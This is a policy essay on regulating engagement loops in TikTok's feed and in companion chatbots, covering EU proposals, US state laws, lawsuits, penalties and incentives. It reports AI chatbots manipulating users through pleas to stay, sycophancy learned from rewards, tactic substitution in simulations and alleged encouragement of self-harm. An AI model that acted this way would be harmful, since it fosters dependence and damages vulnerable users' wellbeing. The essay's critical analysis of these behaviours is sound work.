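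The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a reinforcing loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends. Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One of these is harmless, but officials argue that hundreds or thousands in a row can damage a young or vulnerable person's mental health.

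*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want, stop relying on viewing time to choose videos, and make its controls easier to find and use. Viewing time has the same weakness as return visits, because it rises whether people are enjoying the videos or struggling to look away. In Mariano and Frasca's model of a recommender, dropping viewing time would reduce the weight on engagement, the term that can make the loop unstable.

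A similar order for a chatbot would need different wording, because a thumbs-up is also an explicit signal, and OpenAI believes that rewarding it helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Useful stated preferences would describe what people want in general, such as blunt criticism or no messages after midnight, rather than how they liked the last answer.

TikTok already had measures against rabbit holes, but the Commission found them ineffective. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. The Commission's investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They kept their test methods secret so that platforms could not prepare for them. One official said the team had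 enough information without seeing the exact algorithm.

TikTok acknowledged in its risk report for 2025 that repeated exposure can harm people even if every video follows the rules. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains why outsiders cannot tell whether TikTok had the risk under control. TikTok's main safeguard avoids recommending similar videos one after another, but the report does not state how much repetition is too much. TikTok cited removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges as evidence that its safeguards worked, although this safeguard concerns videos that break no rules. It judged its user controls by how many people adopted them, which does not show whether the controls reduced repeated exposure.

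The company may have better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported, TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how well the changes worked, so a regulator has good reason to demand the results of such experiments. The experiment also left many people without a protection that TikTok had already built.

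TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". All three sets of findings were preliminary when the Commission issued them, and the company can examine and challenge the evidence before a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of its annual turnover. The case shows that regulators can be slow to order design changes. Meta built 15 versions of the model behind its chatbot characters in about 16 months, less time than the Commission needed to reach its preliminary findings on TikTok's recommender.

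### Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act

The Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation directly inspired a rule that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The word "solely" could weaken the rule, since a platform might add one minor signal of another kind and change little else.

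The proposal would also set age limits for social media and video-sharing services. Children under 13 generally could not have an account, those aged 13 and 14 could have a limited account supervised by a parent, and teenagers could open their own from 15. Chatbots would have no minimum age, but younger children would need a parent to enable and control their access. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, asks why a child under 13 could use an AI companion under supervision but not hold an ordinary social media account. She says there may be good reasons for the difference, but they should be based on evidence.

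Article 14 contains the main duties for companion chatbots and general-purpose ones. If minors can use the product, the provider would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- by default, not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards
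- if the chatbot is part of a social network, video platform or game, not activate it automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and make it easy to opt out

Suppose a 14-year-old says goodbye to an AI companion and it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" To enforce the AI Act's ban on manipulation, an authority would have to show significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. A breach of Article 14 would be easier to prove, because the authority would have to show only that the behaviour simulated a relationship in a way likely to create dependence. However, neither the threshold for dependence nor the meaning of "simulate" is clear.

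Even the Commission has described the rule in different ways. Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* (2026). Roeingh reads the text as targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependence, not companionship itself. A provider would need to know which reading a regulator will apply before deciding whether its chatbot may, for example, ask a teenager how an exam went.

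Another gap Roeingh identifies is that Article 14 does not expressly cover model training. A provider could delete the pleas from its system prompt but keep rewarding return visits in training. The next version might then hold a child's attention in another way, just as a model in simulations by Williams and colleagues replaced one harmful tactic with another.

Monitoring after release could catch this kind of substitution, but the proposal exempts micro and small enterprises, and a small company can run a popular companion app on another company's model. Dependence often takes weeks to appear, so a test before release is the check most likely to miss it.

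### Why memory can help and harm

An AI companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday can say today that it missed them. Over weeks, such remarks can make separate chats feel like one continuous relationship. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) lists memory, constant availability, human-like design and mirroring of the user's emotions among the features that create lasting, relationship-like engagement. According to the explanatory text of the KIDS Act, memory also lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns.

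But a chatbot with no memory may miss a crisis. If a teenager mentions suicidal thoughts one evening and writes the next morning that everything is fine, the second message is alarming only in light of the first. Article 14 therefore allows memory where safety requires it.

This exception is hard to build because the provider has to decide in advance which details matter for safety, and some become worrying only in combination. Someone who gives away a guitar, sleeps badly and stops mentioning friends may be in danger, though no single message would trigger an alarm. One possible design would keep safety notes in a separate store that the chatbot could use to recognise a crisis and offer help, but not to make small talk.

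American legislative text quoted by the law firm Fox Rothschild contains a blunter rule, which would bar a companion chatbot from using personal or health information that the user disclosed more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. Read literally, the rule would prevent the chatbot from connecting the teenager's two messages.

An outside auditor could test a limit on memory fairly easily by applying Jarin and colleagues' method to a test account registered to a minor. The audit would not show how the company used any data it kept for safety, so a regulator would also need internal records.

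### The Digital Fairness Act and adult users

The KIDS Act would do little for a lonely adult, but the Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, could do more because it covers consumers of all ages. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which each member state applies through its own law, with a regulation that applies directly across the EU. This change would let the Commission enforce some of the rules itself and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

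Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already governs. A court might have to decide whether a chatbot's own words are part of its interface. There is a good case that they are, since people use the product mainly by conversing with it.

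*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal also turns the Commission's guidance on "transactional decisions" into binding law, so continuing to use a service would clearly count as a transactional decision. That would strengthen a case against pleas that keep people in an app. Under the proposal, someone can also count as vulnerable because of a serious misfortune or personal circumstance, which might cover a recent widower.

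Two other provisions address companies that redesign a product to get round a rule. The Commission could add new manipulative designs to a blacklist without a new law, and the Act would ban conduct that undermines compliance with its digital fairness rules. A provider that replaced forbidden pleas with guilt-inducing notifications could breach the ban and have the notifications added to the blacklist. In Ashby's terms, the blacklist would let the regulator's variety grow with the companies' tactics. However, EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, so companies may dispute how far the Commission can extend the list.

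The proposal would let people turn off addictive features (Stanciuc, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the law still leaves too much work to users. The TikTok findings support this objection, since the platform already offered controls that the Commission considers ineffective. People who struggle to stop using an app may also be the least likely to look for the setting. Turning these features off by default would leave the effort to people who want them, and would show more clearly how many people do.

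None of this is law yet. When the blog described the proposal on 12 November, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions. The new rules would not apply until 12 months after the Act enters into force.

### Companion-chatbot laws in the United States and China

American states have moved faster. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (2026) observes that legislators stopped treating companion chatbots as a low-risk product within about six months. New York passed the first law specifically on these chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts about 100 chatbot bills in 34 states in 2026. Governors had signed 16 of the bills by the end of July.

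China's rules bar companies from offering virtual companions or romantic partners to anyone under 18, according to Malay Mail (2026). The table compares the main duties.

| Law | Duties towards users in general | Further rules for minors |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | Remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human; make reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | None |
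| California's SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Have a protocol to prevent content about suicide or self-harm; warn that companions may not suit some minors; report yearly to the state from July 2027 | Every three hours, remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human; no sexually explicit material |
| Typical state proposals of 2026 | Regular reminders, crisis protocols and safety reports; no posing as a licensed professional | Limits on sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design |
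| China's rules (in force since July 2026) | Do not induce emotional dependence or addiction | No virtual companions or romantic partners |
| Article 14 of the EU's KIDS Act (proposed) | None, once the provider has established that the user is an adult | No features likely to create emotional dependencies; limited memory; risk assessment and monitoring |

A companion chatbot could comply with every duty listed for New York and California and still answer 37 in 100 goodbyes with a plea to stay. Those duties concern people in crisis and users who might mistake the chatbot for a person, but they do not change the provider's reasons for keeping the pleas. Reminders may slow the engagement loop a little, but *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users*, in Tech Policy Press, warns that telling people they are talking to a machine can also increase their trust in it.

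California considered a much stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have prevented companies from offering a companion to minors unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them. Rogers (2026) regards this as a high bar, and Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign the bill. Several campaign groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators weakened it at the industry's request, for instance by exempting smart speakers and video games.

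JCOTS suspects that the long lists of exemptions in some laws may cover mainstream chatbots. It also sees no useful policy distinction between a companion chatbot and a general-purpose chatbot that someone uses for company, because both use the same underlying technology and share many features.

The commission's own recommendations address the loop more directly. They would require a chatbot to be as easy to leave as to stay with, show people how long they have used it, and limit sycophancy in the standard version. Adults could still choose a romantic or more human-like version, but they would have to ask for it and create an account.

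One of the two Virginia bills the commission studied would go further and require providers to detect when a user is becoming emotionally dependent, then act to reduce the risk. This would build a balancing feedback loop into the product. However, the provider would have to analyse people's most intimate conversations and judge whether its own best customers were becoming too dependent.

### Objections to design rules

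Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, makes the most detailed case against many of these laws. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accepts that recent suicides and violence involving young people show a need for effective rules. But she argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies, such as blanket bans and age checks, that cut children off from useful tools. She also advises them not to regulate time limits, blame sycophancy or encourage the idea that chatbots are addictive.

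The worry about lost benefits is serious, because an AI companion can ease loneliness and a shy teenager might use one to rehearse a difficult conversation. The objection is strongest against bans such as China's, which remove the helpful uses along with the harmful ones. It is weaker against rules on particular conduct, since a chatbot that doesn't plead with people to stay can still comfort them. In *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025), ITIF itself called it reasonable to tackle reward systems that encourage people to spend more time online.

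Ambrose is also right to be careful with the word "addiction". In a YouGov survey of 970 French 11- to 17-year-olds, 92% of those who used generative AI said they spent more time than they wanted on at least one such tool. The share was 59% among users of AI companions and 45% among users of general-purpose chatbots. Galissaire, who reports the survey, warns that these answers are not evidence of addiction. A regulator can still act on them without a diagnosis, because many people use a product more than they want to, and the difference between products is a reason to examine how each one is designed.

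Her advice on sycophancy is less convincing. Users tend to prefer flattering answers, so their own choices are unlikely to correct the problem.

#### Evidence of cause

The weakest part of the case for regulation is the evidence that particular features cause harm. JCOTS concedes that there is little scientific evidence of such a link across the population, but still recommends legislation. It argues that governments waited too long for proof about social media, while companies' voluntary promises achieved little and outsiders lacked the data to study the harm. It proposes passing limited rules, requiring companies to report incidents, and reviewing the results after a year.

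That approach is sound for rules that are easy to reverse. If making it easier to leave a chatbot helps nobody, users will have lost very little. A ban on chatbot memory or AI companions needs stronger evidence, because a mistake could deprive people of something they value or hide a warning sign.

#### Age checks

A law that protects only minors requires some way to identify them. The KIDS Act would protect every user unless the provider had established that the user was over 18, so an adult who wanted a chatbot to remember earlier chats might have to prove their age. Ambrose objects to age checks for all users because they would reduce privacy, and JCOTS warns that poorly drafted laws could lead companies to collect more data about children.

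Ambrose prefers a "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps must check for. This needs far less personal information, but it depends on parents knowing what to protect their children from. In the French survey, 40% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, compared with 26% by their parents' estimates. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support in guiding their children's use.

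Parental control has other critics. A proposed federal law, the CHATBOT Act, would require children under 13 to use chatbots through a family account, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that families differ in how they want to raise children.

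Legislators can avoid much of this dispute by applying basic design rules to users of all ages, since a provider does not need to know a user's age to let them end a conversation without pressuring them to stay.

#### Freedom of speech

In the United States, companies could argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies as speech, and users might argue that they have a right to receive that speech. JCOTS thinks it is too early to say whether anyone will challenge the state laws on these grounds, and recommends that legislators target design features rather than content.

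This distinction between design and content works well for TikTok, where the Commission could criticise the way the feed repeats videos without asking TikTok to delete any. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose most important features are words. A limit on memory or notifications clearly regulates design, but a ban on "Please don't leave" restricts what the chatbot says. The best argument for such a ban is that a company produces that sentence to keep a customer, and American law already restricts misleading commercial speech. A court might accept this argument for a ban on false claims to have feelings but not for a general ban on flattery.

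#### A patchwork of state laws

Nearly 100 state bills could leave companies with many different rules to follow. Ambrose thinks this would complicate compliance without protecting children, and President Trump has called for a single federal standard. The problem is real but smaller than it seems, because at least seven states, including Oregon and Georgia, modelled their proposals on SB 243, and a provider could often follow the strictest rule everywhere.

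Federal law could also override the states' rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order to discourage burdensome state laws on AI, with an exemption for child safety. The exemption is one reason why several states concentrated on minors, and adults may have lost protection as a result. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and by August 2026 Congress had not passed a law on chatbots. The bills before it differ widely:

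- The *GUARD Act* (2025), which a Senate committee has sent to the full chamber, would ban minors from AI companions and require age verification.
- The SAFE BOTs Act would require disclosures, crisis policies and a break reminder after three hours for minors, and would block states from legislating on the same matters.
- The Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, which shares the abbreviation KIDS with the European proposal, had passed the House of Representatives. It would require similar reminders and crisis information for minors.

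A single standard would be worth having if it were at least as strong as the better state laws. The main provisions of the SAFE BOTs Act contain no rule against engagement techniques, so using it to pre-empt state laws could stop states from experimenting before anyone knows which rules work. Leaving everything to the states also has a drawback. State attorneys general enforce most of these laws with small staffs while handling many other consumer cases, and they usually have no technical agency to explain what "reasonable efforts" means or to test whether a provider has made them.

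## Changing what companies earn from engagement

Courts and regulators can try to make harmful chatbot designs unprofitable, even if they don't know how to design a chatbot. Courts can award damages, and regulators can impose fines. A company can also change how it earns money or what it rewards its managers for. All these measures leave the design to the company, whose engineers know the product better than outsiders do. But penalties work only if the company expects them to cost more than the harmful design earns.

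### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard reasoning in 1968. A penalty deters a company that cares only about profit if

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that an authority detects and punishes the conduct, F is the penalty, and G is what the company gains.

Suppose a provider earns an extra $10 million a year because its companion chatbot pleads with users to stay, and the chance of punishment is 20%. The penalty must exceed $50 million to outweigh one year's gain. A $20 million fine would be twice the gain, but the company would expect to lose only $4 million, so it would keep the chatbot pleading.

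The longer a case takes, the larger the penalty needs to be. If the case takes four years, the provider can keep using the pleas and collect $10 million at the end of each year. Its owners take the profit out and invest it at 10% a year, so they have $46.4 million when the case ends. Limited liability also restricts what a penalty can do, because owners generally cannot lose more than they have left in the company. If the company has only $60 million, a fine above that amount takes nothing more from the owners.

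| Situation | Gain by the time the penalty falls due | Penalty needed at a 20% chance of punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment after one year | $10 million | More than $50 million |
| Punishment after four years | $46.4 million | More than $232 million |
| Punishment after four years, company has $60 million | $46.4 million | No penalty is enough |

In the last case, the authority would have to raise the chance of punishment above 77%, since 0.77 × $60 million is about $46.4 million. Outside tests and access to company records inform the regulator and also help deter companies by making punishment more likely. Doubling the chance of punishment halves the penalty needed, and raising that chance may be the only way to deter a company with few assets.

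Real companies don't know these probabilities, and many executives care about their reputations or their users. The formula also leaves out the risk of deterring too much. A provider that fears a ruinous lawsuit may withdraw something that helps people, especially if the law is unclear about what counts as harm.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then accused the company of giving children sexual content or encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In May 2025 the federal judge in Garcia's case allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and let Garcia argue that the app was a defectively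 designed product.

Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had contributed to the boy's death. Other companies learned little about what the law requires of them.

The lawsuits may still have changed the product. After they began, Character.AI added messages directing users to mental health resources and stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. That restriction went well beyond what California's SB 243 requires. But senators, state officials and journalists were also pressing the company, so the changes cannot be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

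OpenAI faces similar claims. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI had designed features such as memory and human-like empathy to foster dependence. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help.

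These claims bear on the reinforcing loop because the families blame features that also make people use a chatbot more. If courts hold providers liable for such features, the extra use will also bring legal costs. But wrongful-death cases concern only the most severe harm. Someone who loses two hours of sleep a night to a companion app is unlikely to win a large award and may not find a lawyer willing to take the case.

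SB 243 partly solves this by letting people sue if a breach of the law injures them. They can seek a court order, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The fixed minimum helps when a loss is hard to value, and 100,000 successful claims would cost a provider at least $100 million. However, the law does not forbid chatbots from pleading with users to stay, so users pressured in this way would usually need another legal basis to sue.

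In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software and medically recognised psychological harm, so someone made ill by a chatbot could claim compensation without proving that the provider was careless. They would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the illness, though courts can ease that burden in technically complex cases. The directive probably would not cover ordinary overuse.

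### The social media addiction trials

Social media provides the closest test of whether courts will penalise designs that hold attention. Section 230, part of a 1996 law, gives American companies a strong defence there by protecting them from liability for what other people post. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains how lawyers for young users worked around it by challenging features that a company chooses itself, such as infinite scroll and autoplay, instead of the posts.

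In the first trial, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in the harm. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. In June the judge denied the companies' requests for a new trial.

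Meta appealed in July and Google followed within a week, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Throughout the trial, their lawyers questioned whether the evidence extended to content that Section 230 protects. Meta also argues that teenagers' mental health is too complex to link to a single app. The verdict shows that a jury can accept the design theory, but the theory could still fail on appeal.

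| Case | Outcome in 2026 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kaley against Meta and YouTube | Verdict of $6 million in March | Both companies appealed |
| New Mexico against Meta, over harm to children | Penalty of $375 million in March | Meta said it would appeal |
| 47 states against Meta | $17 billion settlement in August, with changes to Instagram and Facebook | A federal judge approved the deal with 29 states |
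| Two teenagers against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube | All four companies had settled by 2 November | The second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection |

Six million dollars is about 16 minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue. But the case was one of thousands, and 3,000 awards of that size would cost $18 billion, which helps explain why companies settle. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with every company. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap, the last defendant in the second Los Angeles trial, settled three days after Meta.

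The settlement with the states is much larger. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the company will pay roughly one month's revenue. Whether that is enough to deter depends on how much Meta earned from the designs at issue, which the Associated Press does not report.

The agreement also requires Meta to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit displays of "like" counts. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge pressed lawyers on the details before approving the agreement. The design changes may do more for teenagers than the payment, but Meta settled only in 2026, five years after The Wall Street Journal published evidence of the harm and three years after the states sued.

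In a similar case against a chatbot provider, a Section 230 defence looks weaker, because the law protects companies from liability for other people's content and a chatbot's provider generates the words itself. Saved conversations would also give the court a direct record of the chatbot's messages to the user. The provider could still argue that the words are protected speech, or that loneliness or illness caused both the heavy use and the harm.

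### Fines that punish something else

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million in a decision it published in May 2025. It found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages. The fine came more than two years after the authority's emergency order of February 2023, which told Luka to stop processing Italian users' data.

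None of those breaches concerned emotional dependence, so Luka could have corrected them all and still had Replika plead with users not to leave. In the formula above, the fine raised the cost of mishandling data but did not change the gain from those pleas.

A much larger American penalty has the same limitation. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, Claims Journal reports. Meta plans to appeal. Authorities understandably use the laws they can prove a company has broken, and privacy rules are clearer than any rule on dependence. But a penalty can change how a company tunes its product only if the penalty depends on that tuning.

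### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows about limited liability

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Despite its large and devoted audience, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, so the lawsuits were probably not the only cause.

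According to CNN, the company reported assets of $50 million to $100 million. It had been worth $1 billion in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license its technology and bring back its founders, two months before Garcia sued. Investors and founders who received that money do not automatically have to return it to pay later claims. Google was also a defendant in the families' lawsuits and joined the January settlement. Suing Google as well is one way to bring a company with more to lose before the courts.

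Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.ai's consumer business with a bid of over $32 million for the app, brand and AI models, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash portion at $24.7 million. Disney separately bid $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the technology. Neither deal was final as of 5 December. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sales around the end of the month.

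The accounts and chat histories would transfer with the app so users could continue their conversations. A coalition of 42 state attorneys general objected, arguing that the buyer should still have to honor Character.AI's privacy promises. The News International reports that the dispute concerns about 21 million American accounts, over 2 million of them belonging to minors. Character.AI says that no under-18 accounts or data will transfer.

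Buyers in bankruptcy sales can often take over a business free of most earlier claims. People with claims against the old company then share whatever money is left, while the product continues under a new owner. That owner has bought an app that loses money and must cut costs or earn more from users, so engagement pressure could increase just after the original company fails. The court could reduce this risk by making safety commitments a condition of the sale. Legislators could also require providers to carry insurance, so that money is available for claims and an insurer has a reason to check the product.

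### Advertising and subscriptions

Penalties work against the gain from engagement. A company can also reduce the gain by choosing a different source of revenue.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026 and has since extended them to Europe. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that February, argued in the New York Times that the company was repeating Facebook's mistakes. Hitzig expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's principles, but thought the revenue would give the company strong incentives to override its rules later. People have told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs in unusual detail, which would make any manipulation through advertising more serious.

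Testimony about Meta gives this argument some support. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified in the states' case that the company designed its products around how often and how long people used them, even when this harmed users' mental health. He also said that Meta earns nothing from people who put the product down, the Associated Press reports. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, but advertising was still a small share of OpenAI's revenue when its ad revenue passed a rate of $1 billion a year.

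Extra use also costs a company more with a chatbot than with a feed, because each reply uses expensive computing power, while showing one more video costs almost nothing. An advertiser that pays per sale gains nothing from a user who chats for hours without buying. Both facts weaken the incentive to prolong conversations, but computing will get cheaper, and a user who returns every day still sees more advertisements.

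OpenAI's advertising plan of January 2026 sets out several safeguards. The company promises that:

- advertisements will not influence ChatGPT's answers, and will appear separately with a label
- advertisers will not see conversations or buy users' data
- users can turn off personalised advertising
- people under 18 will not see advertisements, and nor will anyone discussing sensitive subjects such as mental health

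Separating advertisements from answers guards against biased advice but does little about engagement, since a chatbot can give honest shopping advice and still encourage people to return too often. Comparing users who see advertisements with users who don't would miss much of advertising's effect, because OpenAI can choose the same model for both groups. A regulator would need to examine how OpenAI chose the model and whether expected advertising revenue influenced the choice.

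OpenAI's promises may matter particularly for European teenagers. The DSA bans online platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but the ban may not cover ChatGPT because the European Commission has designated it as a search engine. Data protection law still limits how OpenAI can use teenagers' information.

Some rivals have avoided advertising. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, though it left room to revisit the decision and said it would explain why if it did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app. That is weaker than Anthropic's promise because it covers only current plans, and neither company has given users a legal right to an ad-free product.

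Subscriptions don't remove the pressure either. Suppose an app costs $20 a month and 5% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber stays for 1/0.05 = 20 months and pays $400. If a guilt-inducing message on the cancellation page reduces cancellations to 4%, the average stay rises to 25 months and the total payment to $500. The provider earns 25% more per subscriber without improving the product, so it has an incentive to keep people subscribed even if they rarely open the app. This is consistent with the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, which found pleading messages in companion apps without advertising too.

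Hitzig suggested that businesses profiting from AI could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. A provider could then offer a free service without selling users' attention, but the size of the grant it receives from the surcharge should not depend on how much people use the service. Governments could also directly tax what companies earn from engagement, as some do with levies on gambling companies. Either measure would need a political decision, whereas a company can change its internal rewards at any time.

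### Pay and responsibility inside the company

A company's revenue affects its product through the people who make decisions. If a product manager's bonus depends on retention, the manager has a personal reason to keep the pleas, whatever the company's principles are.

Georgetown Law (2025) published a list of 17 proposals for reducing sycophancy, written by three former federal technology and consumer protection officials. Several of them concern internal incentives:

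- separate revenue optimisation from decisions about model safety
- name the executives responsible for sycophancy
- disclose who authorised each release
- judge staff and leaders on safety as well as growth
- stop executive pay from rewarding sycophantic designs that improve retention

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general made similar requests in a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Character.AI. They warned about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs and asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to measures such as independent audits, safety tests before release, and a separation between revenue and safety decisions. The attorneys general can sue under state consumer law, though the letter itself was not an order.

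A provider could separate safety decisions from revenue by letting someone whose pay does not depend on growth block an update. This reviewer would see how often the chatbot pleads with users to stay and any signs of compulsive use, but not the revenue the update is expected to add. The product team could still design clingy chatbots, and a chief executive could still replace an inconvenient reviewer. Naming the executive responsible makes such interference easier to trace.

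Managers' pay is harder to get right. A bonus for reducing the number of pleas to stay could lead managers to shift the pressure to notifications, as Goodhart's law predicts. It would probably be safer for companies to stop rewarding retention and to let an independent committee withhold bonuses after a serious failure.

The Georgetown proposals come with no evidence that they reduce sycophancy, and their authors doubt that companies will adopt them unprompted, because the proposals may conflict with how companies earn money. OpenAI took a partial step when it restructured in October 2025. It agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. A board committee can also halt a release. At the top of the company, this is close to the proposed separation, but the agreement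 does not cover the teams that run A/B tests, and it is unclear whether ordinary flattery counts as a safety matter.

There has also been some progress toward making named people responsible. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code for the most capable models, which calls for companies to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level, including the board. The code does not require a company to publish the name of an executive who is accountable for sycophancy.

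There is little public evidence that any chatbot provider has tied executives' pay to reducing sycophancy or dependence. Doing so is feasible, since Microsoft made part of its senior leaders' pay depend on cybersecurity in 2024, after serious breaches. But companies already have a commercial reason to improve cybersecurity, because failures embarrass them and drive customers away. Reducing dependence could instead lower a provider's revenue, because dependent users keep paying.

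An outsider could test whether any of these arrangements works by asking a question from the Georgetown list, which is how often a safety review overrode a commercial priority in the past year. At a company that tests dozens of changes for their effect on engagement, a count of zero more likely means that the reviewers have no real power than that the product team proposed nothing harmful.

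## Incident reporting and recall in aviation and medicines

Even a company with every reason to protect its users has to learn when its product harms them, and so does its regulator. Regulators in aviation and medicine have spent decades building systems that collect reports of harm after a product's release, trace the cause and force a correction. These systems usually work well, but in both fields they have failed badly when a profitable product was at stake.

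### From a pilot's report to a binding order

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

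The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 to fill this gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it, but the space agency NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can therefore report their mistakes to an agency other than the one that licenses them.

Reporting also protects them. Under the terms in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

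- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime, accident or lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it

Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They may phone the person who filed it for details, and they later remove all identifying information and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, they alert whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a usable route.

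The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 106,087 reports in 2023 and about 11,000 a month in 2025, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2025). Its staff have sent about 8,150 alerts in 50 years, roughly one for every 280 reports. The number of reports does not measure safety, because it depends on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. It fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

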